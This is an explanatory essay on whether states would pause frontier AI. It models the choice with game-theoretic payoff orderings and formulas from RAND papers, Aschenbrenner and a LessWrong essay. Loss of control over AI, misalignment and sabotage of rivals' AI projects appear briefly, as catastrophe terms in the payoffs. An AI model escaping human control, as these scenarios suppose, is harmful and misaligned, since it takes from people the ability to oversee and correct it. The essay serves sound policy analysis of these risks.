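# Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game: how states' beliefs about AI catastrophe shape the choice to pause

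## The choice to pause and the games used to describe it

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to developing AI systems more capable than today's best. Several states might agree to one, or a single state might declare one alone. People who favour a pause mostly fear loss of control, in which advanced AI acts outside human control with irreversible consequences. The usual objection is that a state that pauses hands the lead to a rival that does not. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made this objection on September 8, 2026, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said the same day that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

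Commentators often call this predicament a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or state that held back alone could lose to its competitors. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the term to military AI, where he thinks the US and China would both be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma implies that racing is a state's better choice whatever its rival does, so even a government certain that its rival would keep a pause would race.

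Some researchers think "prisoner's dilemma" is the wrong name for the AI race. Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), credit Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with recasting the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game or stag hunt. In that game, each state would rather pause than race, provided the other pauses too.

### What would stop, and who would have to stop it

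A pause would leave existing products available. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now, and businesses would find new uses for them. A pausing state would give up the next generation of systems and any military or commercial lead they would have brought.

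The word "pacing", common in the American debate of 2026, is looser than "pause". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter does not define the mechanisms, as the Center for American Progress observes. Governments have many options between stopping completely and racing. They can slow down a little, exempt military projects, or sign an agreement and break it. The simplest models include only the two extremes. In these models, a state that signs a pause and secretly continues counts as racing while its rival pauses.

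Most of the models also have just two players, the United States and China. Companies in those countries lead the world in frontier AI by a wide margin, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, so a pause that left out either country would let much of frontier development continue. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The two differ in a way that Axios's phrase "any lab or country" obscures, because a government can order all of its own companies to stop at once, but no authority stands over governments. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from its main consequence, which is that states cannot guarantee to keep their promises. It adds that cooperation gets harder as the number of actors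 grows, so a model with two states, if anything, makes cooperation look easier than it is.

### Four outcomes in one table

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Here the players are two states, and each has two strategies, pausing or racing. Racing means continuing to develop frontier AI as fast as possible and accepting more risk for speed. The two states' choices produce four possible outcomes, and a payoff is the value a state puts on an outcome. A state gets T (temptation) if it races alone, R (reward) if both pause, P (punishment) if both race, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it pauses alone. Each cell below gives the state's own payoff and then its rival's.

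| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | R, R | S, T |
| **State races** | T, S | P, P |

A state's best response to a rival's choice is the option that gives it the higher payoff in that column of the table. The state compares R with T if the rival pauses, and S with P if the rival races. If the same option is the best response in both columns, it is a dominant strategy, and the state can choose it without predicting what its rival will do. A Nash equilibrium is a cell in which both states are giving their best response, so neither gains by switching alone. Equilibrium here means only that the outcome is stable, and both states may dislike it.

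Each state ranks the four outcomes from 4, its favourite, to 1, its worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. A state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 by racing and 1 by pausing if its rival races. Racing is therefore dominant for both states, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 from a mutual pause. A mutual pause cannot hold, because either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

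Swapping the top two payoffs, so that R is 4 and T is 3, turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. The best response to a race is still to race, but the best response to a pause is now to pause, so neither state has a dominant strategy. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, mutual racing is an equilibrium because a state does worse by pausing while its rival races, even though both states would prefer a mutual pause. The games differ only in whether a state prefers racing alone to a mutual pause.

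The Axios description fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma. If AI would be safer with everyone slowing down together, then R > P, and if whoever slows alone risks defeat, then P > S. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T > R, meaning that a country would rather race against a paused rival than pause alongside it, and the description does not include that. Capri's reason has the same gap, since fear of falling victim to the other side accounts for P > S, but T > R requires a desire for the solo lead. Bessent's "because the Chinese won't pause" applies only to a racing rival and leaves open what he would favor if China paused.

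### Prisoners, hunters and savers

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police can convict only of a minor charge. If both keep silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the silent partner gets a heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does.

The stag hunt is much older, dating to the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can take a deer only if every man keeps his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it and his companions lose the deer. In Oye's version, each hunter likes a share of the stag best, prefers a rabbit to nothing, and will hold his position only if he believes all the others will hold theirs. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz used the parable to illustrate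 why states under anarchy fail to realise interests they share. People cite the stag hunt as grounds for both hope and despair, and both uses are fair because the game has a good equilibrium and a bad one.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the two games in a 1967 paper on saving for future generations, "Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount". In his isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each person prefers not to save even when everybody else saves, so only enforcement can produce the result they all want. In his assurance problem, each person is willing to save if the others do, so assuring each of them that the others will save is enough.

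Under Sen's distinction, an AI treaty has a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state wants to cheat even if it fully trusts its rival to comply, so the treaty needs penalties heavy enough to push the payoff from cheating (T) below the payoff from mutual compliance (R). In an assurance game, the state wants to comply if its rival does, but fears being the only one. Inspectors might do the same work in both cases, but they would be there to catch cheating so that it can be punished in a prisoner's dilemma, and to show each government that the other has stopped in an assurance game.

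Glenn Snyder added a third game to the comparison in his 1971 paper "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics". In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Snyder saw the prisoner's dilemma as a situation in which both parties want to cooperate but their suspicion of each other gets in the way, and chicken as a contest in which each side tries to prevail.

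### Five orderings

Two more games complete the set that matters for a pause. The table lists all five from one state's point of view.

| Game | Ordering | Best response to a pause | Best response to a race | Reading for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | A joint pause beats a joint race, but a solo lead beats both |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T, P > S and R > P | Pause | Race | The state will hold back if it can count on its rival, and not otherwise |
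| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | The state wants the technology enough to prefer an open race to a joint pause |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause | Two racers are the worst outcome of all, so each state hopes the other will back down |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Pause | Pause | The state thinks further development so dangerous that it would stop even alone |

Deadlock, in which both states prefer racing to a joint pause, looks from outside just like a prisoner's dilemma. The two states race in either game, but in deadlock neither regrets the result, so a negotiator has nothing to offer. Oye's example is the arms race. If the Soviet Union and the United States had both preferred racing to arms control, conflict was inevitable and the word "cooperation" did not apply. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that, on observing conflict, one should consider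 deadlock before puzzling over why two states missed a common interest. Wagner's 1983 article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, goes further and argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars have used them to explain. The warning applies to AI because most of the argument over which game the two powers are in assumes that both would prefer a joint pause to a race. Someone has to establish that before asking whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

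Chicken also has two equilibria, but in each one state races and the other gives way. A state has the preferences that define Chicken only if it would rather see its rival win the race than have both states race. That is hard for a great power to admit, but it is not absurd if two hurried programmes make catastrophe much more likely than one does.

At the other end from deadlock stands harmony, in which a treaty is unnecessary. Oye's case is the pure economic liberal, who thinks a country should keep its markets open no matter what other countries do, and who is in his words "more common on economics faculties than in trade ministries". (He marks harmony by a slightly different test, that a state would rather cooperate unrequited than defect alone, or S > T. The test in the table, that pausing wins in both columns, is the one that makes pausing dominant.)

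The two states may rank the outcomes differently. China might have the preferences of an assurance game while the United States has those of a deadlock, or the reverse. By Oye's definition, if even one government prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, there is no mutual gain for an agreement to secure.

### Payoffs are what a government believes them to be

Each letter in these tables is a payoff, a government's own valuation of an outcome, and it depends on what that government believes about the technology, its rival and itself. International relations scholars made this point about trade and arms long before anyone made it about AI. In Oye's account, causes such as ideology, domestic politics and military technology affect payoffs, which in turn affect cooperation. He cites John Ruggie's finding that as liberal economic ideas spread, governments came to see more benefit in mutual openness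 relative to mutual closure. In Oye's trading example, a liberal and a believer in autarky may face the same tariffs and partners, but because their beliefs differ, the liberal is in a game of harmony while the autarkist prefers mutual protection to mutual openness.

The same thing can happen with frontier AI. Suppose a government puts the chance of catastrophe from racing alone at one in a thousand and prefers a solo lead to a mutual pause. After a laboratory accident, it decides the chance is closer to one in four and now prefers the mutual pause. The chips, engineers and rival are the same, but T has dropped below R. If the government still thinks it must match a racing rival, it has moved from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If its fear grew until it preferred to pause even against a racing rival, it would be in a harmony game.

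A state need not be altruistic to support a pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a halt can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so Beijing might want restraint to protect its own survival.

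*Ninguém freia sozinho* ("Nobody brakes alone", 2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, argues to the contrary that accelerating is the dominant strategy for AI companies no matter how much each executive believes in the risks. That could be true of companies because, by the column's own account, the harm from a badly built model falls on third parties, and an executive can sincerely fear a harm that hardly appears in the firm's accounts. It is much less plausible for a government, because many of those third parties are its own citizens. A leader who expects a catastrophe to reach them, and perhaps to end the regime, has good reason to count it when comparing T with R.

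Each government also has to guess how the other values the outcomes. The rival's decision to race is poor evidence of its preferences, because a state races in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and also in an assurance game if it expects the other side to race. A government that mistakes its rival for a prisoner's dilemma player will race in self-defence, and when the rival races in response, the first government may well conclude that it was right.

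Oye holds that in a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. That is correct for the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It is less reliable for an assurance game between states that are unsure of each other, because a government that gives its rival an even chance of pausing must weigh how much it would lose by pausing alone against how much it would gain from pausing together. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, did consider size, although his model was the prisoner's dilemma. He found cooperation more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, when mutual cooperation brings large gains and mutual conflict does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

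## The argument that racing pays whatever the rival does

Calling the choice to pause a prisoner's dilemma implies that each state has three preferences: racing alone over a mutual pause (T > R), racing over pausing when the rival races (P > S), and a mutual pause over a mutual race (R > P). The first two make racing the dominant strategy, and the third distinguishes the dilemma from a deadlock.

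Advocates of racing rarely argue for all three claims. Most of their evidence supports P > S.

### The case from decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. He expects that the first country to have it will dominate every country that does not.

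Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might produce an equally lopsided result. He expects the advantage to extend even to nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's missiles before launch.

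If he is right, a state that pauses while its rival races risks permanent subjection, and P > S follows easily. He also argues that China could run such a race, because it can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. If it could not, the United States could pause at little risk.

Aschenbrenner says much less in support of T > R. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, would be too easy. He writes that a state would make the dash to gain the decisive advantage and because it feared the other side would go first. The fear again supports P > S. Only the advantage would give a government a reason to race if it were sure its rival had stopped, and Aschenbrenner does not weigh that advantage against the chance that the dash would itself end in catastrophe.

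His essay does suggest an answer. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment, whereas a country with a two-month lead would have no margin. On this view, a lone racer runs far less risk than two racers neck and neck, which raises T and lowers P.

Aschenbrenner compares the tight race with a comfortable American lead and never with a mutual pause, so a low P does not establish that R > P. He hopes that the United States will lead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. A government that shared this hope and expected to win could reasonably prefer the race to a pause that gave up its chance of winning, and it would then have the preferences of a deadlock. Someone could therefore accept everything in the essay and still not believe that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma.

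Beall (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, comes closer to asserting R > P. He wants America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he also says that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with Beijing might be possible if the two countries could verify it. His testimony fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, because a state has little reason to race alone if nobody can win.

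Donald Trump takes the opposite view of the prize. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. But a decisive prize does not by itself produce a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but they add that states put survival first and conclude that the game is a trust dilemma. Whether a large prize makes T > R depends on how it compares with the danger of racing for it.

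### RAND's model of the prize and the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, make that comparison with a single inequality in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The baseline is slower but falls well short of a pause. Exactly one of the countries develops AGI, whatever they choose.

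The country that develops the technology first receives A. The other receives B, which is also positive because that country can adopt it later. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is between 0 and 0.5, and the faster country's chance rises to 1 − x.

If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. This loss represents the misuse of AI, AI that escapes control and conflict between great powers, and it is the same size whether one country accelerates or both do.

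The table gives one country's expected payoffs, beside the letters this report uses for them. The two right-hand columns use invented values (A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25) to show the effect of changing c.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Both keep to the baseline (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
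| Keeps to the baseline alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Call the product of the two G, the gain from speed:

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

T − R equals G − c, so a country does better by accelerating against a slow rival if the gain from speed, G, exceeds the loss from the danger, c. In the example, G is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If c is 10, T exceeds R and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if c is 30, R exceeds T and they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

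Subtracting S from P leaves only G. The cost c drops out because a country whose rival is accelerating bears that cost whatever it does, so only the contest for first place affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related result, in which the expected cost of disaster does not affect a state's threshold for deploying AGI.

R exceeds P by c, which is positive by definition. So the model builds in both P > S and R > P, and leaves only T > R open. Abraham and colleagues show when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Despite their paper's title, they do not show that it is one, and they do not estimate A, B, x or c.

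The condition does help to locate the disagreement. If the loser is conquered, as in Aschenbrenner's account, B is far below zero, which widens the gap between finishing first and finishing second and makes a dilemma more likely. G also cannot exceed half of A − B, because x cannot fall below 0 even if acceleration makes victory almost certain. A government that put c above that limit would keep to the baseline if it trusted its rival to do the same.

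Trust still matters when c is large. With c at 30, two accelerating countries get 30 each when they could have had 60, but a country that slowed down alone would get only 10. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the first-mover advantage, but that the countries may still accelerate. In every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

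They list several assumptions that could change these results. If the laggard can copy the leader's work cheaply, second place might be worth more than first. G would then be negative, and the baseline would be the better choice against either kind of rival. Accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that makes the faster country lose its lead. And if two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, c no longer drops out of the comparison between P and S.

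The model's most important assumption for a pause is that AGI arrives anyway. Two countries at the baseline pace still share the benefits of AGI, so R contains half of A and half of B. Two countries that have paused receive neither while the pause lasts. If A and B measure gains over a world without AGI and c is 10, each country would expect 50 points from an open race and nothing from a pause, so both would rather race and the game would be a deadlock. In the model, R > P always holds for careful development, but an advocate who applies the model to a pause has to defend R > P separately.

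### Penalties and repeated play

Those who reply to the dilemma argument usually accept all three claims but deny that racing is inevitable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, describe mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice for each state. In a prisoner's dilemma, that can be true only if cheating is penalized.

The cheat's expected loss has to exceed T − R, which is 10 points in the example where c is 10. A penalty of 11 would be enough if it were certain, but if the cheat had only a one-in-four chance of suffering it, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

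States that deal with each other repeatedly can impose such a penalty themselves, by withdrawing cooperation later. Game theorists proved decades ago that this can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the players care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

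Abraham and colleagues point out that the standard theory does not fit AGI, because AGI's arrival ends the game. They therefore add a version in which AGI may arrive in any round. Let k (their p) be the chance that a round passes without AGI arriving. In such a round, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline and M (their D) if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F.

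In the simpler form of this game, each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

[(1 − k)/k] × (G − c) < C − F.

G − c is the old comparison between the gain from speed and the danger. C − F is new, and it matters more the further off AGI seems. It can outweigh G − c in either direction. If slower development brings better returns in the meantime, two countries may hold back even though G exceeds c. But if faster development brings better products and more revenue, a country may accelerate even though it thinks the danger outweighs the gain from being first.

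In the other form, the countries can react to each other. They follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the terms rearranged, cooperation holds if

c + [k/(1 − k)] × (C − M) > (1 − k)G + k(F − M).

The left side is what a cheat loses by endangering itself and giving up the better returns from restraint. The right side is what it gains before its rival responds. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, the expected number of future rounds, k/(1 − k), becomes very large and the result depends on whether C exceeds M. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible in that case if joint restraint yields more than joint acceleration before AGI arrives. This condition is hard for a pause to meet, because pausing states give up the products that the next generation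 of AI would have brought.

If the interim returns are all equal, the formula reduces to c > (1 − k)G. Instead of having to exceed the full gain from speed, as in the one-shot game, c has to exceed only that gain multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the round when a country cheats. The cheat has a head start for one round, after which its rival accelerates too and the danger remains. With c at 10 and G at 20, two countries that would both accelerate in the one-shot game can restrain each other if AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in each round. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has cheated and respond, so faster inspection helps by shortening the rounds.

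### Root's sabotage game

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repetition. Root also begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Defecting in this model means damaging the rival's work, rather than speeding up one's own as in Abraham and colleagues' model.

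Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that come from breakthroughs on the way to AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The outlook improves only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

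His finding about repetition is compatible with the standard theory, in which cooperation is one of many possible equilibria and permanent defection is always another. The theory also assumes that the payoffs stay the same in every round. Sabotage may break that assumption, since a state that wrecks its rival's data centres starts the next round ahead. A lead in AI research could also grow from round to round, and a state that has fallen far enough behind can no longer punish defection.

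### Punishing a state that may already have won

Repeated play deters cheating only if there is a later round to punish it in. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round, though they acknowledge that this chance may change as the technology advances. In the example above, c has to exceed only 2 when the chance is 10 percent, so restraint survives easily. At 80 percent, c would have to exceed 16, and the agreement collapses.

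Worse, governments may foresee this. Suppose both knew that from a certain year AGI would be so close that each would cheat. Unless interim returns gave them a separate reason for restraint, they would also cheat the year before, because the race threatened as punishment was coming anyway. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier year, back to the present. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps sustain an agreement, and growing confidence that it is near could undo one.

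Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon study this problem in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In their model, two states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, they have less time left to punish cheating, and verification becomes less effective. Only measures tied to what happens after AGI may still deter cheating. Sytsma and Moon advise states to develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still reinforce them. They also find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheating state shares the risk it creates. But a state that cheats purely to arrive first will stop only if its rival can detect the cheating.

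A short calculation shows how much depends on the prize. Suppose a state cheats on a pause and has a chance h of reaching AGI before its rival responds. If it succeeds it gets T, and if it fails it ends up in an open race and gets P. Honest pausing gives it R. Cheating is a bad bet if

h < (R − P)/(T − P).

With T at 70, R at 60 and P at 50, the state keeps the pause as long as h, its chance of breaking out in time, is below one half. If T rises to 1,000 with the other payoffs unchanged, that limit falls to about 1 percent. A government that takes Trump's remark literally would break the pause for almost any chance of success, unless it feared the catastrophe enough to bring T back down. Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is easy implies that h is also high.

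One remedy is a penalty that takes effect before anyone has won. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a regime in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This would lower h directly, without requiring the winner's consent after the fact. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat is not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. Root's equilibrium suggests a further difficulty, since the threat deters a state only if holding back protects it from sabotage, and in his single-shot game each state sabotages the other regardless.

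The other objection is that the game may continue after one state wins the race. If nuclear powers stayed vulnerable to each other after AGI arrived, the loser could still threaten retaliation, and the winner would have to keep bargaining with it. T would be smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes, and punishment after AGI would remain possible. Whether a nuclear deterrent would survive depends on weapons that nobody has built, such as Aschenbrenner's disarming drones, so any estimate of how much repeated play would discourage racing is still a prediction.

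Governments will act on whichever prediction they believe. Karl Mueller, speaking in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), warns against seeing the competition as a winner-takes-all race in which one state inevitably comes to dominate the world, because states then concentrate on winning and neglect the stability of the race. A government convinced that the first winner will dominate the world will dismiss any threat of later punishment, even if its rival's deterrent would in fact survive.

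## How belief in catastrophe can make a mutual pause preferable

The choice to pause stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a state would rather pause with its rival than race alone (R > T). In RAND's model, this happens when the danger outweighs the gain from speed, but both countries in that model keep developing AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, considers a complete halt instead and gives a formula for how likely a government must think catastrophe is before it prefers a mutual pause to racing alone.

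The essay credits Katja Grace with making the general point earlier. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds. She admits that this is hard to get across when the people involved say they are racing and are plainly going fast. She compares them to chess champions playing each other aggressively, who look as if they must be in a tournament.

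### Building a bomb and firing one

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a social media commentator who argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for stopping AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and fear of retaliation keeps it from doing so. For people who fear superintelligence, Ash wrote, making it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds the technology in secret and keeps control of it. He concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

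The author agrees that building and firing coincide but uses two small games to argue for the opposite conclusion. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, two countries decide whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that alone has the weapons can take 2 from the other. A country therefore gets 1 if only it builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its rival builds.

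In the second game, both countries already have the weapons and decide whether to fire. A country that strikes first gets −2, because the other retaliates. If both strike, each gets −4. A country that holds its fire while the other strikes gets −5, because it has done nothing to weaken the enemy's arsenal. Neither country wants to strike if the other holds its fire, so this is an assurance game.

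If building superintelligence is like firing a weapon, a state that races alone may bring disaster on itself even if its rival never retaliates, because it could lose control of the system it built. But a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed country makes retaliation nearly certain, whereas nobody knows how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence. Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends on how likely that loss of control is.

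### The threshold

In the author's model, the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters. With probability p, the winner loses control of it and both states lose D. Otherwise, the winner gains V and the other state loses L. If neither state builds a superintelligence, nothing happens, so a mutual pause is worth 0. The author gives two racing states equal chances of winning and sets L equal to V, assuming the winner's gain comes from the loser.

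The table gives one state's expected payoffs. The numbers in the two right-hand columns use V = 1, L = 1 and D = 9.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | (1 − p)V − pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − p)(V − L)/2 − pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pauses alone (S) | −(1 − p)L − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent, the payoff order is T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game at 20 percent, where the order is R > T > P > S. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing than by pausing (−1.80 against −2.60).

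The switch comes where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a mutual pause:

(1 − p)V − pD = 0

Solving for p gives

p = V/(V + D)

Above this value, a state prefers the mutual pause. Only the ratio of D to V matters, because the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + D/V). For a government that considers catastrophe as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

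The author calls a ratio of 9 "pretty conservative", since catastrophe here means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction, and thinks 99 plausible. No one has measured the ratio for any government. A leader with a ratio of 9 would be indifferent between the world under a mutual pause and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of uncontested victory and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The threshold is the largest risk of catastrophe that a government would accept to win unopposed. The formula therefore shows how likely a government must think catastrophe is before it prefers a pause, given how much it wants to win and how much it fears disaster, but it cannot show that the government ought to prefer one.

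By the same formula, a government that puts p at one in a thousand prefers a mutual pause only if it considers catastrophe at least 999 times as bad as victory is good. The author compares this to the worry, during the development of the atomic bomb, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations before the first test showed that the chance was small. If the chance had been high enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would also have been a stag hunt.

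The p in the formula is the risk a state runs when it races alone. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety would set p lower than the risk in a close race.

### Why the cost of losing drops out

The threshold does not include L, the harm to a state if its rival wins, although fear of losing dominates the public argument for racing. The threshold compares racing with pausing when the rival has paused, and a paused rival cannot win. The state therefore has to weigh only the benefit of winning against the catastrophe its own racing could cause.

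With p at 20 percent, raising L in the example from 1 to 100 leaves T at −1 and R at 0 but lowers S to −81.8 and P to −41.4. Mutual racing becomes much worse, and pausing alone becomes disastrous. The game is still an assurance game, but a government would now want far more confidence that its rival would also pause before pausing itself.

Ash's fear of a secret project is a fear of S, the payoff from pausing while the other state races, and the threshold does not address it. The author shows that two states above the threshold could keep an agreement, because each would be content to comply while the other did. Ash doubts that either state would dare to rely on such an agreement, and they could both be right about the same two governments. The author makes a milder version of Ash's point, writing that the hard part is "verification and assurance", and does not claim that the politics or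 the personalities would allow a deal.

L also affects the rest of the ordering. If the harm from losing the race is smaller than the benefit from winning it, two racing states can each expect a net gain when p is very low, and the game becomes a deadlock.

### What a pause would cost

Setting a mutual pause at zero assumes that the states give up nothing by stopping. They would in fact give up new medicines, faster growth and whatever else the next generation of AI might have brought. Suppose these lost benefits are worth r to each state. A mutual pause is then worth −r, and racing alone beats it until

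p = (V + r)/(V + D)

With V at 1, D at 9 and r at 0.5, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 percent. Measuring payoffs relative to the pause, as the original formula does, gives the same result. Victory is worth 1.5 more than pausing and catastrophe is only 8.5 worse, so the threshold is 1.5/(1.5 + 8.5), or 15 percent.

Because pausing involves losses, R > P may not hold either. When L equals V, a mutual race is worth −pD, so a state prefers a mutual pause only if p exceeds r/D, which is about 5.6 percent in the example. The game is a deadlock below 5.6 percent, a prisoner's dilemma between 5.6 and 15 percent, and an assurance game above 15 percent. If a government's estimate of p rose gradually from below 5.6 percent to above 15 percent, it would become willing to sign a treaty before it became willing to keep one without penalties.

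A mutual pause could be worth more than zero if researchers used the time to make later development safer. If it were worth +0.5, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

Advocates of a short pause need to explain what would be different when it ended. Suppose both states stopped for a year and then resumed the same race, with the same p and the same chances of winning. Apart from the value of the year itself, the mutual pause would be worth P. In this model T exceeds P whenever p is below 100 percent, so each state would rather race alone during the year than wait. The 10 percent threshold therefore applies to a pause that lasts, or to one that ends only when the danger has fallen.

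### How much a leader wants to win

A commenter on the LessWrong essay questioned whether D is much larger than V. Catastrophe kills everyone, but victory could let the winner direct the resources of the whole reachable universe towards their own values, and someone who added up all that future value might judge V to be as large as D or larger. The commenter at first dismissed this objection because real decision-makers do not reason like utilitarians, but then noticed that ordinary selfishness leads to the same conclusion. An individual leader who gets superintelligence soon could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

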